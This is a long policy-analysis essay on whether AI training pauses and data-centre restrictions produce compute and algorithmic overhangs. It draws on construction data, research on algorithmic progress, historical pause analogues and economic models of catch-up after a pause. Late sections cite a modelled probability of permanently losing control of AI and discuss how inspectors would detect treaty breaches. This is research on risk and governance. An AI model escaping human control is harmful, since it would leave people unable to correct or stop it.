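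### What would reveal displacement

Better evidence would have to come from a pause that lasted at least a year, covered several large developers and had no announced end. Researchers would want each company's purchase plans from just before the pause, its orders during the pause and the delivery dates. Daily records of each company's chip use would show whether freed compute went to customers, went to permitted experiments or sat idle.

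Measuring the effect of a pause on chip orders would also require a comparison group. Suppose paused developers ordered 20 per cent more chips than they had planned, and unpaused ones 15 per cent more. The simplest reading is that the pause raised orders by 5 percentage points and that something else, such as cheaper chips, explains the other 15. But if the unpaused firms bought more because their rivals had stopped, the comparison understates how much the pause raised orders. Rental prices for compute would help detect this, because they should fall if a pause frees compute that nobody else wants and stay high if other users absorb it.

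### When governments restrict the buildings

Unlike a training pause, limits on data centres leave developers free to train whatever they like but make it harder to house and power the chips. In the United States these limits have spread quickly, mostly in response to local opposition. More than 1,000 communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions in 2026, according to Financial Times research cited in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or already imposed a data-centre pause. Cleanview, a company that tracks data-centre construction from satellite images, calculates that these states hold 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity.

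Construction slowed before the elections. Developers started 11.7 gigawatts of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and 8.4 gigawatts in the third. The number of buildings started fell from 96 to 65 between the two quarters, while their average size hardly changed. In October, developers started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure on record. Three very large buildings made up more than a third of that. If they had been started a month earlier, the third quarter's fall would have been about 14 per cent instead of 28.

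The slower quarter shouldn't be attributed to OpenAI's pause in August, because developers have to secure land, permits and power long before construction starts. The October rebound might partly reflect a rush to break ground before new governors took office, much as halibut fishermen hurried to qualify for quotas. To test that, we would need to know whether construction starts rose more in the states where candidates had promised a pause. Two of October's three largest buildings were in West Virginia and Texas, but a few campuses are too small a sample to settle the question.

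Most of the promised pauses would affect projects that haven't started. Builders are already working on 58 gigawatts of capacity, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts now operating. Even if every state banned new starts, American capacity would almost double as long as builders could finish these projects. A short moratorium would have little effect on the amount of hardware in use until they were complete.

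### Regulation, shortages and money

Regulation is only one reason that projects stall. The regulatory research firm RegLayer counts at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. The count is conservative because it covers only the largest projects, but it doesn't separate government bans from other causes, such as equipment shortages. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, grid limits, slow permits and local opposition.

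Lenders have become more cautious as well. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, lost almost a quarter of its market value in one week in October. SB Energy, a developer that has yet to complete a data centre, needs $174 billion to meet its contracts and has postponed its stock-market listing. Nebius, another provider, says it has raised about a fifth of the $250 billion it needs for 5 gigawatts of capacity. Customers also cause some delays. Two former cryptocurrency miners extended their delivery dates on projects for Anthropic, partly because Anthropic and its partner had changed the designs.

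These causes should leave different patterns. A state moratorium stops projects in one state, even those with money and equipment, whereas a turbine shortage or cautious bond investors slow projects everywhere. The causes overlap, because a lender may refuse a project if it fears the state will deny a permit. But so far the national figures fit shortages and finance at least as well as regulation, and most of the state pauses are too new to have had much effect.

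Many planned data centres would not have been built even without a pause. Analysts at Bernstein consider only about 35 per cent of the American pipeline credible, and Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete about half of planned capacity in the near term. The states without a promised pause have 59 per cent of planned capacity, which is more than either firm expects to be built. Developers might therefore be able to move many of the realistic projects rather than abandon them. That assumes the other states can supply enough power, and that plans there are no more speculative than in the nine states with a promised pause. No clear shift between states is visible yet.

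### Self-powered sites and chips without power

Displacement into power plants is easier to see. Data-centre executives say that utility regulators have refused to connect some projects to the grid unless the developers supply their own electricity. A developer that would have bought grid power then has to pay for generators, so the restriction directly causes some extra investment. The generators would remain after regulators lifted the limit. However, turbines are scarce, and regulators can also control fuel supplies. When officials in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, the company issued a legal notice to protect itself in case of delay or cancellation.

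Chips could also pile up if there are not enough buildings to house them. Chris Bryant, a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week, warns that AI companies could end up "with too many chips and not enough operable server farms". A reader commenting on Cleanview's figures claims that Nvidia's supply commitments grew by $111 billion between August and October, mostly for memory. If that unconfirmed figure is right, Nvidia was not planning for buyers to cut back for lack of buildings.

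When an industry grows this quickly, some chips will normally be unused, and the number can be large even if nobody set out to build a reserve. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were working if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six. Three more months of delay would have left another 4 million chips waiting, more than OpenAI and Anthropic had between them.

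Chips have been getting about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a buyer who expects a long pause would do better to postpone the order or sell the chips to someone with space to install them, possibly in another country.

Data centre owners can also fit more computing power into their existing buildings. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. On Epoch AI's figures, replacing H100s with GB200s raises the compute from each megawatt by about 76 per cent, if the building can cool and power the denser equipment. A limit on new data centres makes this upgrade more attractive, so it could increase spending on the newest chips even while construction falls.

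## Algorithmic progress under a compute limit

Even if a cap on training runs lowered spending on chips, it would not stop researchers from looking for methods that need fewer of them. Each successful method lets a developer do more with the chips it already owns. The amount of latent capacity that builds up this way depends on how fast methods improve while the largest runs are forbidden, and on whether the cap leads developers to put more effort into methods.

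### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Carlsmith uses the best-known estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed halved about every 8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 14 months). At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

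Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, so its estimate also includes improvements that developers make after pretraining. That estimate is about 3.5 times a year, with an interval from roughly 2 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same estimated capability with different amounts of compute. The reductions range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because there are so few suitable models.

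*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the full range of estimates of algorithmic progress as 3x to 60x per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x. The estimates that use the most data are near the bottom of Barnett's range, so 3x to 6x seems a reasonable basis for planning. Planners can use 60x to test how badly a plan could go wrong.

A developer whose compute has been cut to a tenth needs methods ten times as efficient to match its earlier results. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, this takes log 10 ÷ log r years.

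| Yearly gain from better methods | Time to make up a tenfold cut | Time to make up a hundredfold cut | Growth in effective compute under a fixed cap, compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 41% |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 53% |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years | 72% |

The last column assumes that research continues as before while the largest permitted run stays the same size. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about 5 times a year. If methods also improve 3 times a year, effective compute grows 15 times a year, or 3.9 doublings. A cap leaves only the threefold gain from methods, or 1.6 doublings. A cap could therefore more than halve the pace of progress without slowing algorithm research.

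Carlsmith applies the 8-month doubling time to a rogue developer that keeps working while the leader pauses. With 10 per cent of the leader's compute, the rogue would catch up in a little over two years, and with 1 per cent in about four and a half. Ho's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years for the 10 per cent case. The calculation assumes that the rogue gains from new methods at the rate the whole field has been producing them. A pause could lower that rate, although Carlsmith adds that AI systems that do research could raise it. If methods took 16 months instead of 8 to double in efficiency, the rogue would need twice as long.

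### What past inventions needed

To see how a cap on compute might affect research, Barnett compiled a catalogue in 2025 of 36 pretraining inventions, including the DeepSeek methods discussed earlier. Each invention appears in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 (an open model from Meta) or one of their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

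He then counted how many of the inventions researchers could have developed under various compute caps. They could have developed about half if no project could use more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half.

The two caps would have blocked different work. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips, so it would have passed both. ZeRO, a technique for training very large models on many chips, needed almost no computation, but its inventors tested it on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A quarter of the inventions needed negligible computation. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model.

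The catalogue counts a minor adjustment and the Transformer as one invention each, so half of the inventions is not the same as half of the progress. The count also leaves out failed experiments and most later testing at full scale. But it exaggerates the effect of a cap in one way, because researchers facing one could have planned fewer experiments or run their hardware for longer.

Research has also been getting more expensive. Among inventions that used more than a negligible amount of computation, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. Barnett calculates that if the trends continue, the median invention in 2028 will need about 10^24 operations and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at that level might slow algorithmic progress, but they would be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier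 models in 2025. On this evidence, a cap that blocked only the largest runs would leave researchers free to develop most new methods.

### A model in which compute drives research

Whitfill and colleagues expect progress to depend much more on compute. Their model has two equations:

task length = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that AI agents complete in half of their attempts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, developed this measure. A higher β means ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a higher λ means extra experiments help more.

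Researchers don't appear in the second equation. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth of experimental compute eventually halves the growth of efficiency. Because task length and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that if the growth of all research and training compute halves, the growth of task length will halve too. When they add human researchers to the model and let the number of researchers keep rising while compute growth slows, the growth of task length falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

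They illustrate this with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI agents would first complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50 per cent reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

These delays depend on an untested assumption about what limits the discovery of new methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rises with training compute roughly as their model requires. But that relationship doesn't show whether compute limits discovery. Compute, staff and efficiency have grown together, so the historical trend could also fit a world where good researchers are the main constraint. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their assumption is contestable.

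In the model, progress continues, but more slowly, when experimental compute stops growing. Suppose a developer's methods were tripling in efficiency each year when its experimental compute stopped growing. With β = 1, A would then rise by the same amount each year, and a tenfold improvement would take about 8 years instead of 2.1. With β = 0.5, it would take about 4 years. Carlsmith's rogue developer, which has little compute for its own experiments and cannot use anyone else's discoveries, might be in this position.

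### Why the two papers disagree

Barnett's caps apply to a single project, while Whitfill and colleagues model all of a company's research spending. Finding one method that works may take many failed attempts, so a company with twice as many chips could find new methods faster even if a typical successful invention needs only a few chips. Barnett's upward trend suggests that even the successful experiments have needed more compute each year, which fits Whitfill and colleagues' paper better than his main result does.

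A cap on frontier runs also differs from the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast, because it fixes C while leaving E free to grow. Their equations can be applied to this case. If experimental compute keeps growing as before, methods improve as fast as ever. Task length grows about half as fast as it did, because one of its two sources of growth has gone. (This uses a value of 0.95 for λ/β, which the authors take from an estimate for OpenAI.)

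The same equations give a rough estimate of displacement. Suppose final training runs took a fifth of a company's research and training compute, the guess used in the previous section, and the cap led the company to spend that fifth on experiments. Its experimental compute would be a quarter higher than without the cap. Methods would improve faster until the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancelled the extra speed, leaving them about 24 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been. If efficiency normally triples each year, that is about ten weeks of progress. If final runs had taken half of the compute, the gain would be about seven months. Moving the freed compute into experiments would therefore matter, but over a pause of several years it would add much less than the progress that would have happened without it.

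### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A company with capped compute could also hire more people. Whether this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies came to use far more of it per employee. Their estimate, based on the size of this response, is 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

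Their alternative model measures compute by the number of experiments near frontier size that a company could afford. As frontier models grew, each experiment became more expensive, even though a single operation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is about zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but the estimate is supposed to come from changes in that number, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also unreliable because it uses the same assumed figures for research compute, and headcounts that include sales and office staff. Nobody yet knows whether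 the elasticity is above or below 1.

If the second model is right, a cap on training runs would make compute less of a constraint on research into models of the permitted size as companies' research compute grows. Near-frontier experiments came to require more compute because the frontier kept moving, and a cap stops it. A company with enough compute for one experiment at the permitted maximum today could run two once its research compute doubles. Compute would still hold back methods meant for larger models, since nobody could try them.

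A training pause normally allows inference, so a company could use its spare chips to run AI systems that do research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once such systems match experts and cost the same to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also cite Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

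If the elasticity is well above 1, this extra labour could push progress far above a factor of 3 a year during a pause. If it is close to zero, most of the AI systems doing research would be idle for lack of chips to run experiments on. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on the elasticity mixed. Either way, rates measured when people did nearly all the research are an uncertain guide to progress during a pause that starts now.

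### Gains that appear only in large runs

Past rates may also mislead because some of the gains came from training runs getting larger. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without a set of well-known improvements. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that the Transformer replaced. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, most of which did not appear in these small experiments.

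Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes that help more as runs get larger. One is the Transformer, which was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2017 runs. They calculate that at the scale of 2023 runs, even an early Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient.

The other change corrected a mistake about how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues worked out a split from fairly small training runs, and two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that it gave too little weight to data. The two splits work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but Hoffmann's does better in larger runs. At the scale of 2023, the correction was worth a factor of about 3.7.

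The two changes make up 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues can account for, measured in doublings. Those gains total 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, which is still below Ho's estimate. Their evidence for large runs is also indirect, because they extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than a large modern model has.

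If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rate of progress measured while runs were growing fast does not apply to a developer whose runs stay the same size. For tiny runs of 10^16 operations, they think a decade of algorithmic progress may have amounted to only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35 times a year. At that rate, making up for a tenfold cut in compute takes nearly eight years. A cap on frontier runs would be far above 10^16 operations, and developers would keep all the benefit that existing methods give at the permitted size, but lose the extra benefit those methods would have given in the next, larger run.

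Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, make a similar distinction but expect a restricted developer to do better. In tests on small models, the improvements they class as compute-independent raised efficiency by up to 3.5 times. Those they class as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse and matched the older methods only as the models grew. They conclude that hardware limits may slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

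It isn't always obvious which class an improvement belongs to. Sanderson and colleagues put mixture of experts, one of DeepSeek's main ways of saving computation, among the methods that depend on compute, while Gundlach and colleagues treat it as doubling efficiency at any size.

### Proven methods and untested ideas

When an improvement helps equally at every size, a small training run is enough to prove that it works. FlashAttention, for example, produces the same mathematical result as the calculation it replaces but runs faster, which can be confirmed without training a frontier model. Developers can accumulate such methods during a pause and use them immediately in their first large run afterwards. These methods are only partly latent capacity, because developers will already have used them to improve their permitted models. Lifting the limit adds only the benefit of using them in a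 larger run.

Methods that help only in large runs are harder to develop for later use while compute is limited. A team may drop one after it does badly in a small test, or keep it without knowing whether it works at scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that compute limits therefore make such methods harder to discover as well as to use. After the limit ends, developers would have to try them in large runs, and some would fail, just as some of the warheads that Los Alamos certified during the first test moratorium failed when they were later tested. In AI, Kaplan's recipe was a clear rule that competent researchers drew from small runs, but it turned out to be wrong for large ones. A developer coming out of a long pause could waste its first large run on a similar error.

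A lower cap leaves more new methods untested. If developers may still train at today's frontier scale, they can test a method at every scale up to that one and have to guess only about the next step. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and may get better at it. But under a cap as low as GPT-2's training compute, almost any claim about how a method would perform in a modern frontier run would be a guess.

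### Continuation or displacement

None of this evidence shows displacement. Almost all of it comes from years when the leading developers' compute was growing, so we can't infer from it how they would behave under a binding cap. Barnett has no measurements to support his suggestion that scarcity would push researchers towards methods that need less compute, and DeepSeek's record, discussed earlier, is also inconclusive.

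Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly 1. By the rule derived earlier, a cap on training compute then makes better methods more valuable only if the price elasticity of demand for capability is below 1. A government in a race would probably meet that condition and pay for more algorithm research, while an ordinary company would probably cut its research budget.

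The case that algorithmic progress would continue under a compute cap is much stronger than the case that the cap would attract extra effort. Most inventions in Barnett's catalogue needed far less compute than a frontier training run, and a cap on frontier runs doesn't restrict smaller experiments. Even in the model where research depends most on compute, methods improve without slowing as long as experimental compute keeps growing. This is a problem for regulators whether or not the cap attracts extra effort. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run just below a fixed threshold can achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much compute when the threshold was set. Barnett therefore argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well.

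## How fast capability catches up when a limit ends

When a limit on training ends, developers will probably have more chips and better methods than they have ever used in one training run. The fifth premise of the backfire argument is that they would turn these into capability so fast that the world would end up worse off than with no limit. Capability jumps this way in only one of the two simple models from AI Impacts, the one with instant catch-up.

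Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and a pause holds it still for two years. In the catch-up model, the developer gains 20 points almost at once when the pause ends. In the delay model, it goes back to gaining 10 points a year and stays 20 points behind where it would have been without the pause. A developer that gained 15 points a year after the pause would fall between the two models, closing the gap by 5 points a year and catching up after four years.

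A laboratory that pauses for two years while its rivals continue loses two years of its lead under the delay model, but under the catch-up model it recovers the lead as soon as it resumes. Two objections to a pause, that it would end in a sudden jump in capability and that the leader would permanently lose its place, therefore weaken each other.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of pauses often make three claims as if they were one.

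| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Progress after the pause is faster than before it | Useful inputs grew during the pause, and developers can put them to work quickly |
| Capability returns to the path it would have followed | The inputs grew about as much as they would have anyway, and developers lose little by skipping the steps in between |
| The outcome is worse than with no pause | The harm from sudden progress, plus any other cost of waiting, outweighs the benefit of the extra time |

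A developer that gains 15 points a year after the pause is progressing faster than before, but for four years it remains behind where it would have been without the pause. How fully it catches up does not determine whether the pause was a mistake. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he considers delaying a technology that might save many of them a harm in itself.

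All three claims came up in a 2023 online debate among people who thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. He wrote that a six-month pause lacked support partly because of the overhang argument that hardware would keep improving, so six months of gradual progress would become "one giant jump". Gradual progress seemed safer because developers can find and fix problems while their systems are still fairly simple.

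Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, expected governments to exempt hardware research from it. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. She worried about sudden progress because it would give developers less time to study each system, correct it and use it to help oversee the next one. She also thought safety researchers would gain little from the pause, since they would have nothing stronger than GPT-4 to work on.

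By Belrose's figure, hardware would improve by only about 15 per cent during a six-month pause. But the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, mostly because developers have spent more on them. If spending sustained that growth during a pause, the first run afterwards could be 2.2 times as large as the last one before it if the pause lasted six months, and 25 times as large if it lasted two years. The size of the jump after a pause therefore depends much more on whether developers keep buying chips than on how fast the chips improve.

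According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. This was an argument that a short pause would be useless, but it also weakens the warning that capability would jump when the pause ended, because a pause that delays hardly anything can't leave much to catch up on.

### What decides between the two models

AI Impacts raises one way to think about catch-up, which is to ask how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018 with a run of the same size. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute matters most and a developer with enough chips can skip ahead. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need methods and experience that they get from the steps in between.

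Intermediate training runs probably matter to some extent. AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 operations, far larger than anything developers had attempted in 2023, to go better if the same laboratory completed a run a tenth of that size a year earlier, but it doesn't know how much better. Kaplan's mistaken recipe gives a rough idea, since correcting it was worth about 3.7 times as much compute at the scale of 2023. If a developer made an equally large error in a run 25 times the size of its last one, straight after a two-year pause, it would get the benefit of less than seven times as much compute. It could correct the error in the next run, but the gain would then come in two smaller steps instead of one jump.

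Developers must also be able to enlarge their training runs quickly, which is easier with chips they already own than with data centres they have yet to build. OpenAI seems to have had room for a much larger run even without a pause. If its flagship model trained on the equivalent of 15 per cent of the chips the company had at the end of 2025, a run on all of them could have been more than six times as large. But OpenAI needed the other chips to serve paying customers and run experiments, which is one reason not to attempt such a run. Another may be that a far larger run is wasteful until researchers know how to use it.

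AI Impacts describes two extremes. In the first, developers can efficiently convert money into training compute, and compute alone determines capability. In the second, paying for a training run far larger than any before brings almost no gain. The closer reality is to the second extreme, the less a stockpile of chips helps a developer make a jump in capability.

How fast capability catches up also depends on what the limit forbids. If a ban covered releasing models but not training them, laboratories could keep learning how to build stronger ones. When the ban ended, they could release their latest model at once, so the public would see a jump in capability even though the laboratories had made steady progress.

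The limit also has to end suddenly. Jeffrey Heninger argues that this is unusual, because the coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is about to expire, while the industry that opposes it probably has less money and influence than before. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. In Germany, a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

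Governments may lift a limit slowly because they fear a jump in capability. But these examples concern limits that authorities chose to relax. A country that breaks an agreement can resume without permission, as fast as its chips and staff allow, much as the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1961. A limit is therefore more likely to end gradually when a government repeals its own law than when a rival leaves a treaty.

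### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts doubted that a great historical parallel existed, because it would need an input like training compute that kept growing until something outside the technology stopped its use. Heninger still looked for one in 2023. He examined several hundred graphs, drawing on AI Impacts' 21 case studies of technological progress and a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries, most of which record a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time.

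He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found something like it, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully permitted. Only the land speed record showed faster progress after a pause with an outside cause, and it was an imperfect match.

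| Date | Driver | Engine | Speed over a mile (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | John Cobb | piston | 368 |
| September 1947 | John Cobb | piston | 394 |
| August 1963 | Craig Breedlove | jet | 407 |
| October 1964 | Craig Breedlove | jet | 526 |
| November 1965 | Craig Breedlove | jet | 601 |
| October 1970 | Gary Gabelich | rocket | 622 |

Heninger argues that the Second World War drew industry away from racing cars while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The armed forces had priority for those engines, and private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. Breedlove's 1963 run then broke a record that had stood for 16 years (Michigan Public, 2024). AI Impacts calculates in *Historic trends in land speed records* that the record had been rising by 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car broke it in 1964, and by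 164 mph a year from then until late 1965.

Despite its better engine, Breedlove's first jet car beat Cobb's last record by only 13 mph. Fourteen months later, after rivals had built their own jet cars, he went 119 mph faster in an upgraded car. Even this rapid progress didn't quite bring the record back to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1965 the record didn't change for another five years. The case supports the claim that progress can be much faster after a pause, but not the claim that it fully catches up.

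The cause of the pause is also uncertain. Cobb was racing again by 1947, in the car he had driven in 1939, so the war alone can't account for the 16 years that followed. The sport's rules may have contributed. Since 1924 the body that certified car records had required the engine to drive the wheels, which a jet engine doesn't do. Officials at first treated Breedlove's record as unofficial, and the governing bodies for cars and motorcycles didn't agree to recognise jet cars for the absolute record until December 1964. Money was also short. Heninger suggests that if the record had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier and progress would have been smoother.

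The other candidates fit less well. The capacity of fibre-optic cables followed almost exactly the shape Heninger was looking for, but the pause came from within the technology, because one new generation of cable needed three simultaneous design changes. Progress in particle accelerators sped up whenever physicists adopted a new design and slowed as they exhausted it. Prohibition in the United States was an actual ban, which ended in 1933 after 13 years, but Heninger could find no comparable figures for the cost of making alcoholic drinks before and after it. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in costs.

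Heninger concludes that overhangs are uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The survey is good evidence against treating full catch-up as the normal result of a pause, but it is weaker than its several hundred graphs suggest, because most of them describe technologies that nobody stopped. The relevant cases are technologies that came to a halt for outside reasons while their inputs kept improving. Heninger doesn't say how many of these there were, and the number may be very small. One partial catch-up among five such cases would be much weaker evidence that overhangs are uncommon than one among several hundred.

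A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected on different grounds that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which a pause stops. Progress in AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if developers pause. If so, few of Heninger's cases could have shown an overhang.

He answers that record-breaking cars account for practically none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in racing did not slow engine makers, whereas AI developers are among the main buyers of the chips they use. As the evidence on chip orders suggested, this difference should matter much more in a long pause than in a short one. The land speed record may therefore be a fair guide to a pause of a few months, when chips already ordered keep arriving, but a poor guide to one long enough for manufacturers to cut back.

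### A model in which compute keeps growing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show what follows if a pause has no effect on the growth of compute. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. That figure and several others are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so Gan's numerical results are illustrations and not forecasts.

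Capability grows according to a simple rule:

speed of progress = productivity of research × √(compute used for research)

Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. Research also becomes ten times as productive over the whole period, since better models help build their successors. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year.

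At full speed, the developer devotes half of its compute to capability research. If it waits a year before starting, it has four times as much compute, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. It can therefore follow the original path exactly one year late and use the other seven eighths for safety research or customers. Gan calls this a replay. It produces the same outcome as the delay model only because the developer chooses not to use its extra compute to go faster.

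A developer in a hurry would go back to using half of its compute for capability research. Gan's equations then give these dates, in months from the start of the period:

| Point on the capability scale | No pause | One-year pause at the start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 12 | 12 months |
| Halfway | 15.1 | 21.1 | 6.0 months |
| End | 18 | 23.2 | 5.2 months |

After the pause, the developer covers in about 11 months what would otherwise have taken 18. It recovers only 6.8 of the 12 months it lost, because it still has to do the research it missed. This result falls between the catch-up and delay models.

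Catch-up could be quicker under the limits that governments are most likely to adopt. Gan's pause stops capability research completely, whereas a cap on large training runs would let researchers keep improving their methods, leaving less to make up afterwards. The square root is an assumption, though, and if extra compute speeds up research by less than that, the developer would recover less of the lost time.

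The model describes accumulation but not displacement, because Gan fixes the growth of compute in advance and no limit can change it. He lists this as a limitation and notes that a laboratory allowed to use only a certain share of its compute for research could invest in more compute to restore its speed. His equations still show how much displacement a full catch-up would need. To reach the end of the scale in month 18 despite a one-year pause, the developer would need, from month 12 onwards, about 4.9 times the compute it would otherwise have had. Even if it moved every chip into capability research, it would need about 2.4 times as much. None of the evidence from chip export controls or the 2026 pauses suggests displacement on that scale.

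If the pause lowers investment, the developer catches up less. If compute had stopped growing for the year and then resumed at its old rate, every date in the middle column of the table would be 12 months later. The developer catches up only because chips keep arriving during the pause.

Growing compute also shortens the time a rival needs to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower who is six months behind. Even if both comply, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The result is almost the same, 5.8 months, if the period of rapid progress would take 36 months at full speed instead of 18. Inspectors would therefore have about half as long to discover a breach and respond.

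### Whether the faster progress adds to the danger

Gan separates two dangers that the speed of progress after a pause affects differently. The danger from having a powerful model in use builds up month by month, and faster for more capable models. The danger from training a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody yet knows, depends on how far capability rises. Many people who worry about overhangs, however, assume that rapid progress after a pause is more dangerous than the same progress at a normal pace.

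Gan assumes that the monthly danger from advancing is proportional to speed. A developer that advances twice as fast faces twice the monthly danger for half as long, so the total danger from advancing is the same. But the faster developer also spends less time with each dangerous AI model along the way, so rapid catch-up lowers the total risk in Gan's model.

Gan isolates this effect by assuming that safety research achieves nothing. At full speed, the probability of permanently losing control of AI is 75 per cent. This figure is again the AI Futures Project's judgement and is much higher than many other estimates. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers it by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 per cent. The developer spends the year with a model that is still fairly weak, then passes through the more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause.

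A pause can lower or raise total risk depending on when it starts. The time it saves later changes little with the starting date, but waiting is more dangerous when the model that remains in use is more capable. If a 12-month pause starts after month 12.8, the year of waiting adds more risk than the faster progress removes.

The effect of the early pause depends on how sharply danger rises with speed. On Gan's figures, if doubling the speed roughly tripled the monthly danger from advancing, the pause would make almost no difference to the total risk. If it quadrupled the danger, the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 78 per cent. Belrose's argument gives a reason to expect something like this, because developers who move quickly have less time to notice a fault in one model before they build the next. But nobody has measured how danger changes with speed, and faster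 progress alone isn't enough to show that a pause makes the outcome worse.

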